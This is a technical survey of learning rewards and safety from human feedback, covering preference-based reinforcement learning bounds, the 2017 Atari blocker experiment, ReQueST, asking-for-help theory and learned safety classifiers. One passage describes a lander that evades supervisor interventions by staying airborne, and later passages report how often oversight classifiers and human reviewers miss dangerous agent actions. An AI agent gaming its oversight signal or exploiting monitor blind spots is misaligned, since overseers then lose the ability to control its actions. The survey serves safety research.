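Standard reinforcement learning observes a reward at every step, including steps taken only to learn how the environment works. According to Kong and Yang, it needs at least on the order of max(dim_R, dim_P)²/ε² reward observations, where dim_P is the complexity of the transitions. If dim_P is 50 in the robot example, the formula gives 250,000 observations for ε = 0.1 and 25 million for ε = 0.01.

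### The margin carries the result

Kong and Yang make three main assumptions about the teacher. One of the candidate models must describe the teacher's answers correctly, and the random errors in different answers must be independent. The third, the margin assumption, is that for every state-action pair, the probability that the teacher answers "good" differs from one half by more than Δ. The true reward is defined as the answer the teacher gives more than half the time, so a mistake the teacher makes consistently becomes part of the goal.

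The program needn't know the margin in advance. It can try ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on until its predictions are all clearly on one side of one half, which adds only a logarithmic factor. But a margin must exist, and real tasks have borderline cases. In an appendix, Kong and Yang allow some pairs to be arbitrarily close to a coin toss, as long as such pairs are rare. When the share of ambiguous pairs shrinks in proportion to the margin, the bound on the number of labels for a tabular environment becomes

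H · dim_R² · (H⁸S²A²/ε⁴ + H⁶S⁴A²/ε²)

Without the margin, the bound on the number of reward questions again depends on both the size of the environment and the target accuracy, so the theorem loses the independence from them that makes it remarkable.

This is only an upper bound, so a better method might need fewer labels. For a related problem, however, *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) also proves a lower bound. The agent faces one decision at a time and can ask a teacher to compare two actions, which it does only if more than one action could still be the best. If the best action always wins by a clear gap, the number of queries is at most about the squared eluder dimension divided by the squared gap, and it hardly grows with the number of decisions. But for any method that keeps its regret to the order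 of √(A·T) with A actions and T decisions, there is some problem with a gap of √(A/T) that requires on the order of T queries, a constant fraction of all decisions. With four actions and 10,000 decisions, that gap is 0.02.

Kong and Yang's simulations, in a random two-step environment with 20 states and five features, agree with the theory on the role of the margin. After 100 labels, the learned policy fell short of the best one by an average of 0.05 with a margin of 0.02, but by only 0.005 with a margin of 0.1. With a margin of 0.05, reducing the shortfall to 0.02 took about 70 chosen labels, compared with about 200 random ones. Reducing it to 0.01 took about 150 labels, after some 2,000 steps of exploration. The formula without its constants gives 20,000 labels for this case, so it is a poor predictor of actual numbers.

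Two labels, like comparisons, can't distinguish a catastrophe from a nuisance. Kong and Yang extend the theorem to rating scales, but finer scales reduce the largest possible margin, Δ. On a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, Δ cannot exceed 0.05, compared with 0.5 for two labels. With the largest possible margin on each scale, the finer scale needs 100 times as many answers.

### Choosing pairs of trajectories in advance

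*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to comparisons. The method first learns a model of the environment without rewards. It then repeatedly selects two policies whose trajectories would differ most in ways that earlier choices have not covered, until it has enough pairs. The agent runs each pair once to produce two trajectories. People compare the trajectories only after all of them have been collected, and the program then fits a reward that is linear in d known features.

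Ignoring the horizon and the size limits on features and weights, Zhan and colleagues' method needs on the order of κ²d²/ε² comparisons. An earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues needed (S²A·d + κ²d²)/ε², because it required a comparison for every new pair of trajectories it collected. The newer method still needs that many trajectories, but people don't have to judge all of them. Unlike Kong and Yang's bound, this one depends on ε because the rewards can take any value, so rounding can't remove small errors. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many noisy answers.

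The factor κ comes from the Bradley-Terry model. If P is the probability that the teacher prefers the better trajectory when the two returns differ as much as possible, then κ = 1/(P·(1 − P)). For returns between 0 and 5, P is 99.3% and κ is about 150. For returns between 0 and 10, κ is about 22,000.

Zhan and colleagues reduce this factor by having the teacher compare two actions in the same state, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. The factor then depends on the most reward that a single wrong action can lose, which is small if the agent can recover from its mistakes but still large if the agent is next to a lava pit. The teacher also has to be able to judge long-term consequences.

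### Making the algorithms practical

Finding the two most different policies requires a maximisation that is computationally intractable even in tabular environments, as Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) note in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) makes the same objection to earlier preference-based algorithms for tabular environments.

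Instead of searching, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' program draws a reward function at random, with the most variation in directions that earlier answers left uncertain. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm finds a good policy for it, and the teacher compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. This method takes on the order of κd³/ε² comparisons. The table shows the values of both formulas for five features and an ε of 0.1, without constants and with the same κ for both methods.

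| Highest possible return | κ | Zhan and colleagues | Schlaginhaufen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 65,000 | 64,000 |
| 3 | 22 | 1.2 million | 280,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 57 million | 1.9 million |

A second version of the algorithm collects trajectories in batches and asks only about the most informative pairs in each batch. It stops asking when the chosen pairs provide as much information as one question about every pair would have. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, this version did as well as training on the true reward and needed far fewer queries than the version that asked in every round. The teacher was also simulated. The algorithm has to train a new policy in every round, so it saves human time but uses more computation.

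Other researchers have addressed κ itself. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the problem partly to the choice of opponent. If a language model's new answers are always compared with those of a weak reference model, they nearly always win, even when they are mediocre. Their method therefore periodically replaces the opponent with an improved policy. It was the first method of this kind whose bound grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the range of rewards.

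Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, went further for problems in which each decision stands alone. In their regret bound, κ multiplies only a term that becomes negligible in the long run. The main term depends on how informative comparisons are among the best options, where the outcome is close to even. They conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct observations of the reward, but with a κ of 22,000, the κ term may take a very long time to become negligible.

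A poor rule for choosing comparisons can still waste them. Many algorithms are optimistic, meaning they try options whose reward might be high. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that such algorithms can keep comparing options without resolving the differences that matter, so regret grows linearly for an exponentially long time. Li and Yan's own method directs queries towards the differences most relevant to improving the policy, an approach that Hu and colleagues' experiments also supported.

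### What a second task can reuse

Since the exploration ignores the reward, one record can serve many tasks in the same environment. If the delivery robot later has to clean the building, it can use the record it already has. In Kong and Yang's theorem, the exploration needed for several tasks grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of tasks. But each task still requires its own labels, so ten tasks like the one above would take about 28,000. Zhan and colleagues' method can even reuse the same pairs of trajectories, as long as the new reward is linear in the same features, but people have to compare them again.

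A record that has to serve every conceivable reward function takes more exploration. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proved that this requires at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² trajectories. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that the requirement can fall by a factor of S if the record only has to serve a limited list of reward functions fixed in advance. For environments whose transitions may change from step to step, *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) gives the current figures as SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε for a limited list and at least S²AH³/ε² for all rewards. The full saving appears only when ε is very small, because otherwise the second term for the limited list is larger than the first. With 1,000 states and ten steps, the second term is larger until ε falls below 0.0001.

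None of this carries over to a changed environment. If someone moves a wall, the recorded transitions are wrong and the agent has to explore again. The learned reward may still be right about familiar situations, but the proof doesn't cover state-action pairs that are possible only in the changed building. Transferring a goal between environments requires different theorems, such as those on demonstrations across a series of tasks.

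The bounds also don't account for the harm exploration can do. An agent that seeks out whatever it has seldom tried will step into the lava, probably more than once, because one visit doesn't use up the bonus. Outside a simulator, someone would have to prevent this, and the number of labels doesn't include that work. For tabular environments, Kong and Yang offer the alternative of starting from existing data, such as recordings of people doing the task. The bound on labels stays the same, and the planner penalizes actions that are rare in the data. But the quality of the resulting policy depends on how well the data cover what the best policy would do.

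## Blocking catastrophic actions: the 2017 human-intervention experiment

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured how much human work it takes to keep an exploring agent from causing catastrophes. In each of three Atari games, a person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action, and then a classifier took over. In two games, agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. In the third, catastrophes became 50 times rarer but did not stop.

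### Replacing the person with a classifier

As in Abel and colleagues' lava grid, the person blocked catastrophic actions and the agent received a penalty for attempting them. The person also replaced each blocked action with a safe one. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for a table of blocked actions, so Saunders and colleagues trained a neural network, the "blocker", on every frame the person had seen, together with the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it.

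The game ran slowly while the person watched, then paused while the blocker trained. After that it ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours with the blocker in the person's place. The blocker stays in place indefinitely, because the agent may try a dangerous action again long after it seemed to have learned to avoid it.

Blocking a harmless action slows the agent's learning a little, but missing a catastrophic one allows the harm the blocker is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore blocked every action whose danger score exceeded a threshold. Such a threshold can start very low, so that the blocker stops many harmless actions, and then be raised until the agent can learn the game. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a blocker works when catastrophes are rare. In Pong, about one frame in 166 was a catastrophe, so a classifier that never blocked anything would have been right 99.4% of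 the time.

Nothing in Atari is catastrophic, so the researchers chose outcomes to forbid. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. A person can prevent all of these at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, since the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

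### Results in the three games

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Blocking prevented all of them in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, blocking only reduced deaths, from 5,000 per million frames to 100.

The Road Runner agent had found behaviour that an early version of the classifier did not recognise as dangerous. The researchers then searched the 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the classifier. This reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001.

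Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a large enough penalty would make blocking unnecessary. They trained agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but could still take them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in an episode. (In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out a large penalty.) These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

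The researchers traced this to forgetting by testing the Pong agent that had trained with a blocker. They counted how often it still attempted a catastrophe after mastering the game. They also tried turning off further learning, and making the agent always take its most probable action instead of drawing one at random.

| Further learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
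| On | Random draw | 0.012 |
| On | Most probable | 0.079 |
| Off | Random draw | 0.003 |
| Off | Most probable | 0 |

With learning on, always taking the most probable action increased the number of attempts, so random draws were not the cause. Switching off learning cut the attempts by three quarters or more. An agent that avoids catastrophes gets no new experience of them, and training on the rest of the game gradually overwrites what it learned about them. In an ordinary Pong agent that had mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent that learns only from penalties has to cause a catastrophe now and then to keep learning to avoid them. The researchers ran this test only in Pong, so forgetting may not be the whole explanation in the other two games.

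### How much human time it takes

The person has to label every frame until the blocker has enough examples to learn from, so

human time = time per label × number of frames

Catastrophes are rare, and the blocker needs a certain number of them. The number of frames is therefore the number of catastrophes needed times the average number of frames it takes to see one:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

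In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 frames, and needed 120 of them:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s ≈ 4.4 hours

The 120 examples were enough because the catastrophe was so simple. The factor of 166 was low because a new agent tries the forbidden move all the time. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and attempts fell to about one in 100,000 frames. If the person had started with an agent that was already this careful, the calculation would have been

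0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s ≈ 110 days

That is 110 days around the clock, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts, to train a classifier to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left, and once the person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier. It rarely went under the other two barriers, and the researchers estimated that collecting examples there would take 70 hours of labelling. They avoided this by also starting episodes in the centre and on the right.

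Some catastrophes are rare because the agent takes a long time to reach them. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need 100 million frames to find all the rooms that have ledges to fall from. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a human would need two and a half years to watch them all. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of the method would not scale to such games, let alone to more varied environments.

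The formula also shows how to reduce the human time needed. People cannot judge a frame in much less than 0.1 seconds, so faster judgments would save at most a factor of eight in Pong. The number of frames per catastrophe matters most because it can vary by a factor of hundreds. An agent could lower it by deliberately seeking out dangerous actions early on, while the person is there to block them. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) reports a related result in a small navigation task, where blockers trained on 500 to 2,000 overseen steps were on average 20% more accurate if the data came from an agent that learned a model of its environment.

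The person could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar, harmless situations. This is safe only if the program always calls them back in time. Later theorems give guarantees for agents that decide for themselves when to ask for help.

### Using the blocker with other agents

Saunders and colleagues trained the Pong blocker on one agent's mistakes, then used it unchanged on others. These included agents with different network designs and settings, one that used a different learning algorithm, and one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered Pong. Once humans have provided the labels for the first agent, later agents in the same game need no further human time.

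Reusing a trained agent, by contrast, increases the labelling needed. An agent that has learned to avoid catastrophes in an earlier environment is safer from the start, but this behaviour may not carry over to the new one, so the agent may still need a blocker. Because it rarely acts dangerously, people must spend longer labelling to collect enough dangerous examples to train the new blocker, as in the 110-day calculation.

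The successful reuse involved a single game and a very simple catastrophe. A blocker that recognises danger only at the last moment is also of little use if the agent can reach a state from which every action leads to failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) addresses this problem with a learned model of the environment. A person labels images as failures or not, and the program uses the model to compute which situations lead to failure and how to avoid them. The resulting filter can supervise any policy for the same robot, and computing it requires no further possibly dangerous trials.

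A blocker doesn't specify what the agent should do instead. The Atari agents could learn that from the game's score, but many robots have no score. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander whose supervisor steps in whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid interventions by landing gently or by staying in the air, and an agent trained only to avoid them learned to stay in the air.

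They measure how informative a supervisor's interventions are by the largest difference in true return between two policies that both minimize interventions. If the supervisor objects to every departure from the best policy, the difference is zero, and avoiding interventions is enough. If the supervisor prevents only one bad action, the difference can be huge. To address this, they keep the agent close to an earlier policy that can already do part of the task. With this addition, agents improved consistently even when interventions were rare or uninformative.

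### Asking about hypothetical behaviour

In the Atari experiment, the agent had to attempt a catastrophe before the person could label it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement with ReQueST, a method that invents examples of behaviour and asks the user about them. So the number of observations per catastrophe no longer depends on how often a real agent gets into dangerous situations.

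ReQueST first learns a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions. It then uses the model to construct trajectories, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from these labels. The agent then simulates the consequences of possible actions in the environment model and chooses those with the highest predicted reward.

Each query is the trajectory τ that maximises

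J(τ) + λ · ln p(τ)

Here p(τ) is how plausible the environment model considers the trajectory, and λ sets how much plausibility matters. The score J comes in four versions, which the program uses in turn:

- Disagreement among several reward models leads to examples that the program is unsure about.
- High predicted reward exposes behaviour that the reward model wrongly considers good, before a real agent can exploit the mistake.
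- Low predicted reward produces dangerous behaviour, which ordinary data rarely contain.
- Distance from earlier queries adds variety.

In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to a goal while avoiding a trap. It trained from a corner far from the trap but was tested from the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe states without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that requested feedback only on real behaviour in training never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

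This test favoured ReQueST because the users were simulated, the researchers wrote the environment model by hand, and the program could ask about any position in the square. When the test started from the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. In a harder test, a car-racing game with a learned model, it did better than the alternatives from the same starting conditions. Dropping the low-reward queries hurt its performance the most.

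Learning the environment model may itself be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues learned theirs from random exploration, which can reach unsafe states. They point out that one model can be reused for any number of later tasks, so this harm need occur only once per environment.

### Tests with real people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) replaced the random exploration with human play. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena, one of them behind a gate. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each and were told to stay away from the edge. The program learned its environment model from 15,000 of their trajectories. One contractor per round then watched clips generated by the model and drew a curve rating each moment. Rating 700 clips took ten hours.

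An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times during training. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, and its training had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes by contractors while exploring. An agent moving at random ate one apple and fell off in about half of its episodes.

The environment model took 160 of the 170 hours of human work, so asking better questions could save at most ten hours, and performance had already levelled off after about 250 clips. Rare examples were a problem here too. In a version with simple "good", "neutral" and "unsafe" labels, only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, and the agent barely learned to eat one. The curves worked better because they also rewarded approaching an apple, although the researchers still had to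 program a bonus for eating it.

The method also relies on there being nearly unsafe states that people can recognise. A contractor can walk close to an edge without falling, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording the movement with plastic cups, hoping that the model's predictions will carry over to porcelain.

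Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, timed real users on the car-racing game. The best ReQueST model needed 3,675 labels, which took about 102 minutes of answering. The user also had to wait about 242 minutes while the computer built the clips. In their own method, DROPJ, the user instead drives in the learned model for five minutes, deliberately making mistakes, and the program cuts the recording into clips. Answering 500 questions about pairs of these clips took about 66 minutes. The total was about 71 minutes, compared with 344 for ReQueST.

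DROPJ also addresses the inability of a comparison to distinguish a catastrophe from a nuisance. The user first marks whether each clip is safe. If only one is, the reward model is trained to predict a 100% chance that the user prefers it. If both are safe and the user likes one more, the target is 75%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a target of 75% corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, while a target of 100% pushes the difference up without limit. The car learned to slow down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain preferences, but it scored lower.

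Neither method drove on real grass during training, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent did so for about 50,000 steps. But this comparison excludes the 600 episodes of the real game that the researchers had already played, some with deliberate mistakes, to provide data for the environment model. The 71 minutes also exclude that work.

### Learned safety checks since 2025

People already correct AI agents while using them, so examples of interventions accumulate without a separate labelling phase. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks with a web-browsing agent and trained language models to predict when the user would step in. People intervened at about one step in seven, so examples were far more common than in Pong. The best model was right at 85.3% of steps, the same as always predicting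 "no intervention". Its F1 score for interventions, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with both misses and false alarms, was only 0.30. Predicting an intervention at every step would have scored 0.26.

The 1,247 training steps contained roughly 150 interventions, more than the 120 catastrophes that were enough in Pong. But web users stepped in for many reasons, from wrong clicks to preferences they had never mentioned, and some hardly ever stepped in. Learning from such varied interventions requires more examples, and the number of examples needed is the last factor in the human-time formula. Pooling data from several people may help. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) uses a user's earlier decisions and those of similar users to predict whether that user will let an agent see their data. In its user study, people's decisions were consistent within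 one area of life and carried over to other areas.

Interventions also tend to come late when the action runs at normal speed. For physical robots, *ValueFormer* (2026) therefore starts each "failure" label 1.5 seconds before the operator took control.

A classifier can also follow written rules instead of imitating people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such classifier, a language model that checks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Dangerous actions were so rare that the developers had only 52 real examples to test it on, and it missed 17% of them.

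People may do much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But attention also declined with practice, as testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

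When a person misses a catastrophe, it goes ahead and also gives the classifier a wrong label. This is a problem for any method that treats a person's decisions as the standard. In the Atari experiment, two of the researchers watched the agent themselves, and even their Road Runner labels needed correcting.

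## Asking a mentor for help when mistakes cannot be undone

Suppose an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other to a state that gives 0, and the agent can never leave either state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. If the agent picks the good action with probability p, it loses about (1 − p)·T on average over T steps. If the actions' effects were swapped, the same agent would lose about p·T. At least one of these losses is T/2 or more, so no way of choosing gives sublinear regret in both cases.

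Most theorems about reinforcement learning assume that the agent can recover from every mistake or that it periodically returns to the start. Others measure regret only from the agent's current state, so an agent stuck in a trap where every action is equally bad has no regret. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter.

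If a mentor knows which action leads to Heaven, the agent needs to ask only one question. The agent decides when to ask, so the mentor doesn't have to watch every step, as the person in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiment did. But the agent has to recognise that it needs help before it acts.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. At each step it sees an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. The payoff μ of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is the agent's chance of getting through the whole run:

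chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all T steps on the same inputs, minus the agent's chance. Even if every action is 99.9% safe, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is only 0.999^10,000, about 1 in 22,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as T grows. They choose the agent's settings for a particular T, so an agent meant for a longer run is more careful from its first step.

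The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. To act without asking, it has to rely on what the mentor did in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption behind this local generalization. If x and x′ are two inputs, then

|payoff in x of the mentor's action for x − payoff in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L · distance between x and x′

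With L = 2 and inputs 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action from one input to the other reduces safety by at most two percentage points. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a description that recorded only size, and a better description would have to place the two spots far apart. In the lava grid, moving right can be correct in one cell and fatal in the next. L is therefore at least 1 per cell, so the mentor's answer about one cell guarantees nothing about its neighbour.

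### When asking occasionally is not enough

Local generalization alone doesn't ensure that an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking only occasional questions. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that for any algorithm whose number of queries is sublinear in the time horizon T, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows.

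The proof draws each input at random from between 0 and 1 and divides this range into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is just as safe at the edges, but its payoff dips to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, the lowest that local generalization allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The mentor's answer about one section therefore doesn't help with any other, and the agent has to guess in sections it hasn't asked about.

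Each wrong guess carries little risk, but the risks add up. For example, with a million steps, 1,000 questions, about 32,000 sections and L = 1, the agent guesses on about 97% of its steps and is wrong half the time. That makes about 480,000 wrong guesses with an average risk of 1 in 126,000 each, which leaves about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With 100 million steps, 10,000 questions and a million sections, that chance is below 1 in 200,000.

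In this construction the mentor's policy can follow any pattern at all across the sections. A guarantee becomes possible if the agent knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues allow two ways of limiting the class:

- Its VC dimension is finite, and the inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. For a robot with a single unknown speed limit it is 1, because no policy in the class treats a faster setting as safe and a slower one as unsafe.
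- Its Littlestone dimension is finite, in which case an adversary may choose the inputs. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, even if the learner finds out the right answer after every guess.

Under either condition, their algorithm's total regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero. Ordinary online learning also works under either condition when no mistake is catastrophic. An agent with a mentor and local generalization can therefore avoid catastrophe wherever either condition makes ordinary learning possible.

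### Three steps from prediction to reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe could stand still forever if that were safe. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues added the goal of earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. Regret now compares the mentor's run with the agent's separate run from the same start. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret grows at every later step.

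The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts with a learner that predicts the mentor's action and is shown the correct action after every prediction. In the first reduction, the agent asks the mentor on about k of the T steps, chosen at random, and trains the learner only on those answers. Because these steps are a random sample, a learner that makes at most d mistakes on them makes about d·T/k mistakes over the whole run.

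The second reduction limits the harm that each mistake can do. When the learner proposes an action, the agent looks through its stored answers for the most similar state in which the mentor took that same action. If this state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks and does what the mentor shows. A delivery robot might therefore ask in a corridor it knows well, because the learner proposes turning left and the mentor has only ever gone straight there. If a similar state does exist, the agent takes the proposed action. By local generalization, this costs at most L·ε in safety even when it isn't what the mentor would have done. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the totals are

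loss of safety ≤ L · ε · d · T/k

number of queries ≈ k + (1/ε)ⁿ

The dimension n is how many numbers describe a state. Covering the space with answers no more than ε apart takes roughly (1/ε)ⁿ questions.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that safety also brings reward. Local generalization now applies to what happens next, so an action copied from a similar state must lead to nearly the same next states with nearly the same probabilities. The payoffs can then stand for the probability of staying out of any set of bad states. Because the agent never sees payoffs, the safety bound holds for every such set at once, and the agent ends up in roughly the states the mentor would have reached. Any deviation can cost at most one unit of reward on each of the T steps, which gives

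regret ≤ (T + 1) · loss of safety

If the loss of safety approaches zero as T grows, the regret is sublinear.

### What the exponents mean

Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The regret and the number of queries then both grow in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

In one dimension (d = 1) and over a million steps, the agent asks for help about 32,000 times. It makes about 32 mistakes, and each reduces safety by at most 0.001·L, so the total loss is at most about 0.032·L. Multiplying this by a million steps gives a regret of at most about 32,000 if L = 1. The table compares the 2024 and 2025 bounds for a million steps, again without constants and logarithms.

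| Dimension n | Loss of safety, 2024 | Queries, 2024 | Loss of safety, 2025 | Queries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 370,000 | 0.18 | 180,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 530,000 |

The 2024 algorithm is slightly safer but asks the mentor more often. In ten dimensions neither bound is very useful, since the agent asks on more than half its steps and the loss of safety could still be large.

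The 2025 agent asks for help on a share T^(−1/(2n+2)) of its steps, which falls slowly as T grows. In one dimension, the share reaches 1% after 100 million steps, or about four months at ten decisions per second. In ten dimensions, reaching 1% takes 10⁴⁴ steps. A robot with a camera receives thousands of numbers at a time, so it would need a far more compact description of its surroundings. These are upper bounds, and the number of questions could be much lower, as it was in Kong and Yang's simulations. Plaut and colleagues also expect the agent to need far fewer questions if it starts with recordings of the mentor, because it would not have to cover the whole space with questions.

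The regret exponent is large because the agent has to learn about every region of the space separately, not because some actions are irreversible. According to Plaut and colleagues, Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite environments where the agent can recover from every error.

The theorem also requires the agent to observe its state completely and to measure distances between states correctly. Meeting the second requirement would take a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The theorem also measures regret against the mentor's performance, so an agent that follows its mentor into lava has no regret.

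### Earlier guarantees

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand over any step to an advisor. The advisor may be far from optimal but must never enter a trap, and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. From time to time it draws one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best plan for it. If the advisor might take the planned action under every hypothesis still on the list, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates and learns from what the advisor does.

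The Heaven or Hell problem has two hypotheses, and under each the advisor takes only the good action. The agent delegates once, sees which action the advisor takes, and drops the hypothesis under which that action is bad.

Kosoy measures time by the discount factor γ, using 1/(1 − γ) in place of T. The bound on regret grows as T^(3/4), and the bound on the number of delegations, which holds with high probability, grows only as T^(1/4). For a million steps, these factors are about 32,000 and 32. Both bounds also grow with roughly the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses multiply them by about 1,000. Regret is measured against the best possible policy, so in the long run the agent can do much better than its advisor. But the theorem covers only finite lists of hypotheses, states and actions, and it assumes that one of the hypotheses is true.

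In 2019, Maillard and colleagues published a different kind of guarantee, also for finitely many states. Their agent asks for rollouts, in which someone continues from the current state so the agent can see what happens. According to Plaut and colleagues, the regret and the number of rollouts both depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and both grow linearly with T in the worst case.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, dropped the restriction to finitely many states. Their agent can consider infinitely many possible worlds, even every computable environment. At each step it takes the most probable worlds until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and finds the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. This makes it avoid anything new, since an untried action usually turns out badly in at least one of these worlds. The agent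 also samples a world and a mentor policy from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if that policy would earn more in that world than the agent's own worst-case reward, by more than a random margin.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking approaches zero, but they did not show how fast. The comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so it doesn't rule out that the agent has already made a mistake it cannot undo. A separate theorem addresses this by showing that, for any event in a broad class, the designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, it never causes the event for the first time. They don't have to specify the event in advance. But if the mentor causes the event, the guarantee no longer covers the agent doing the same. The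 calculations are also intractable, so nobody can run this agent exactly as defined.

### Do trained agents know when to ask?

The agents in these theorems can judge what they don't know, either from exact distances or from a list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Neural networks trained in the usual way have neither. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent trained this way asks for help at the right moments in CoinRun, a platform game.

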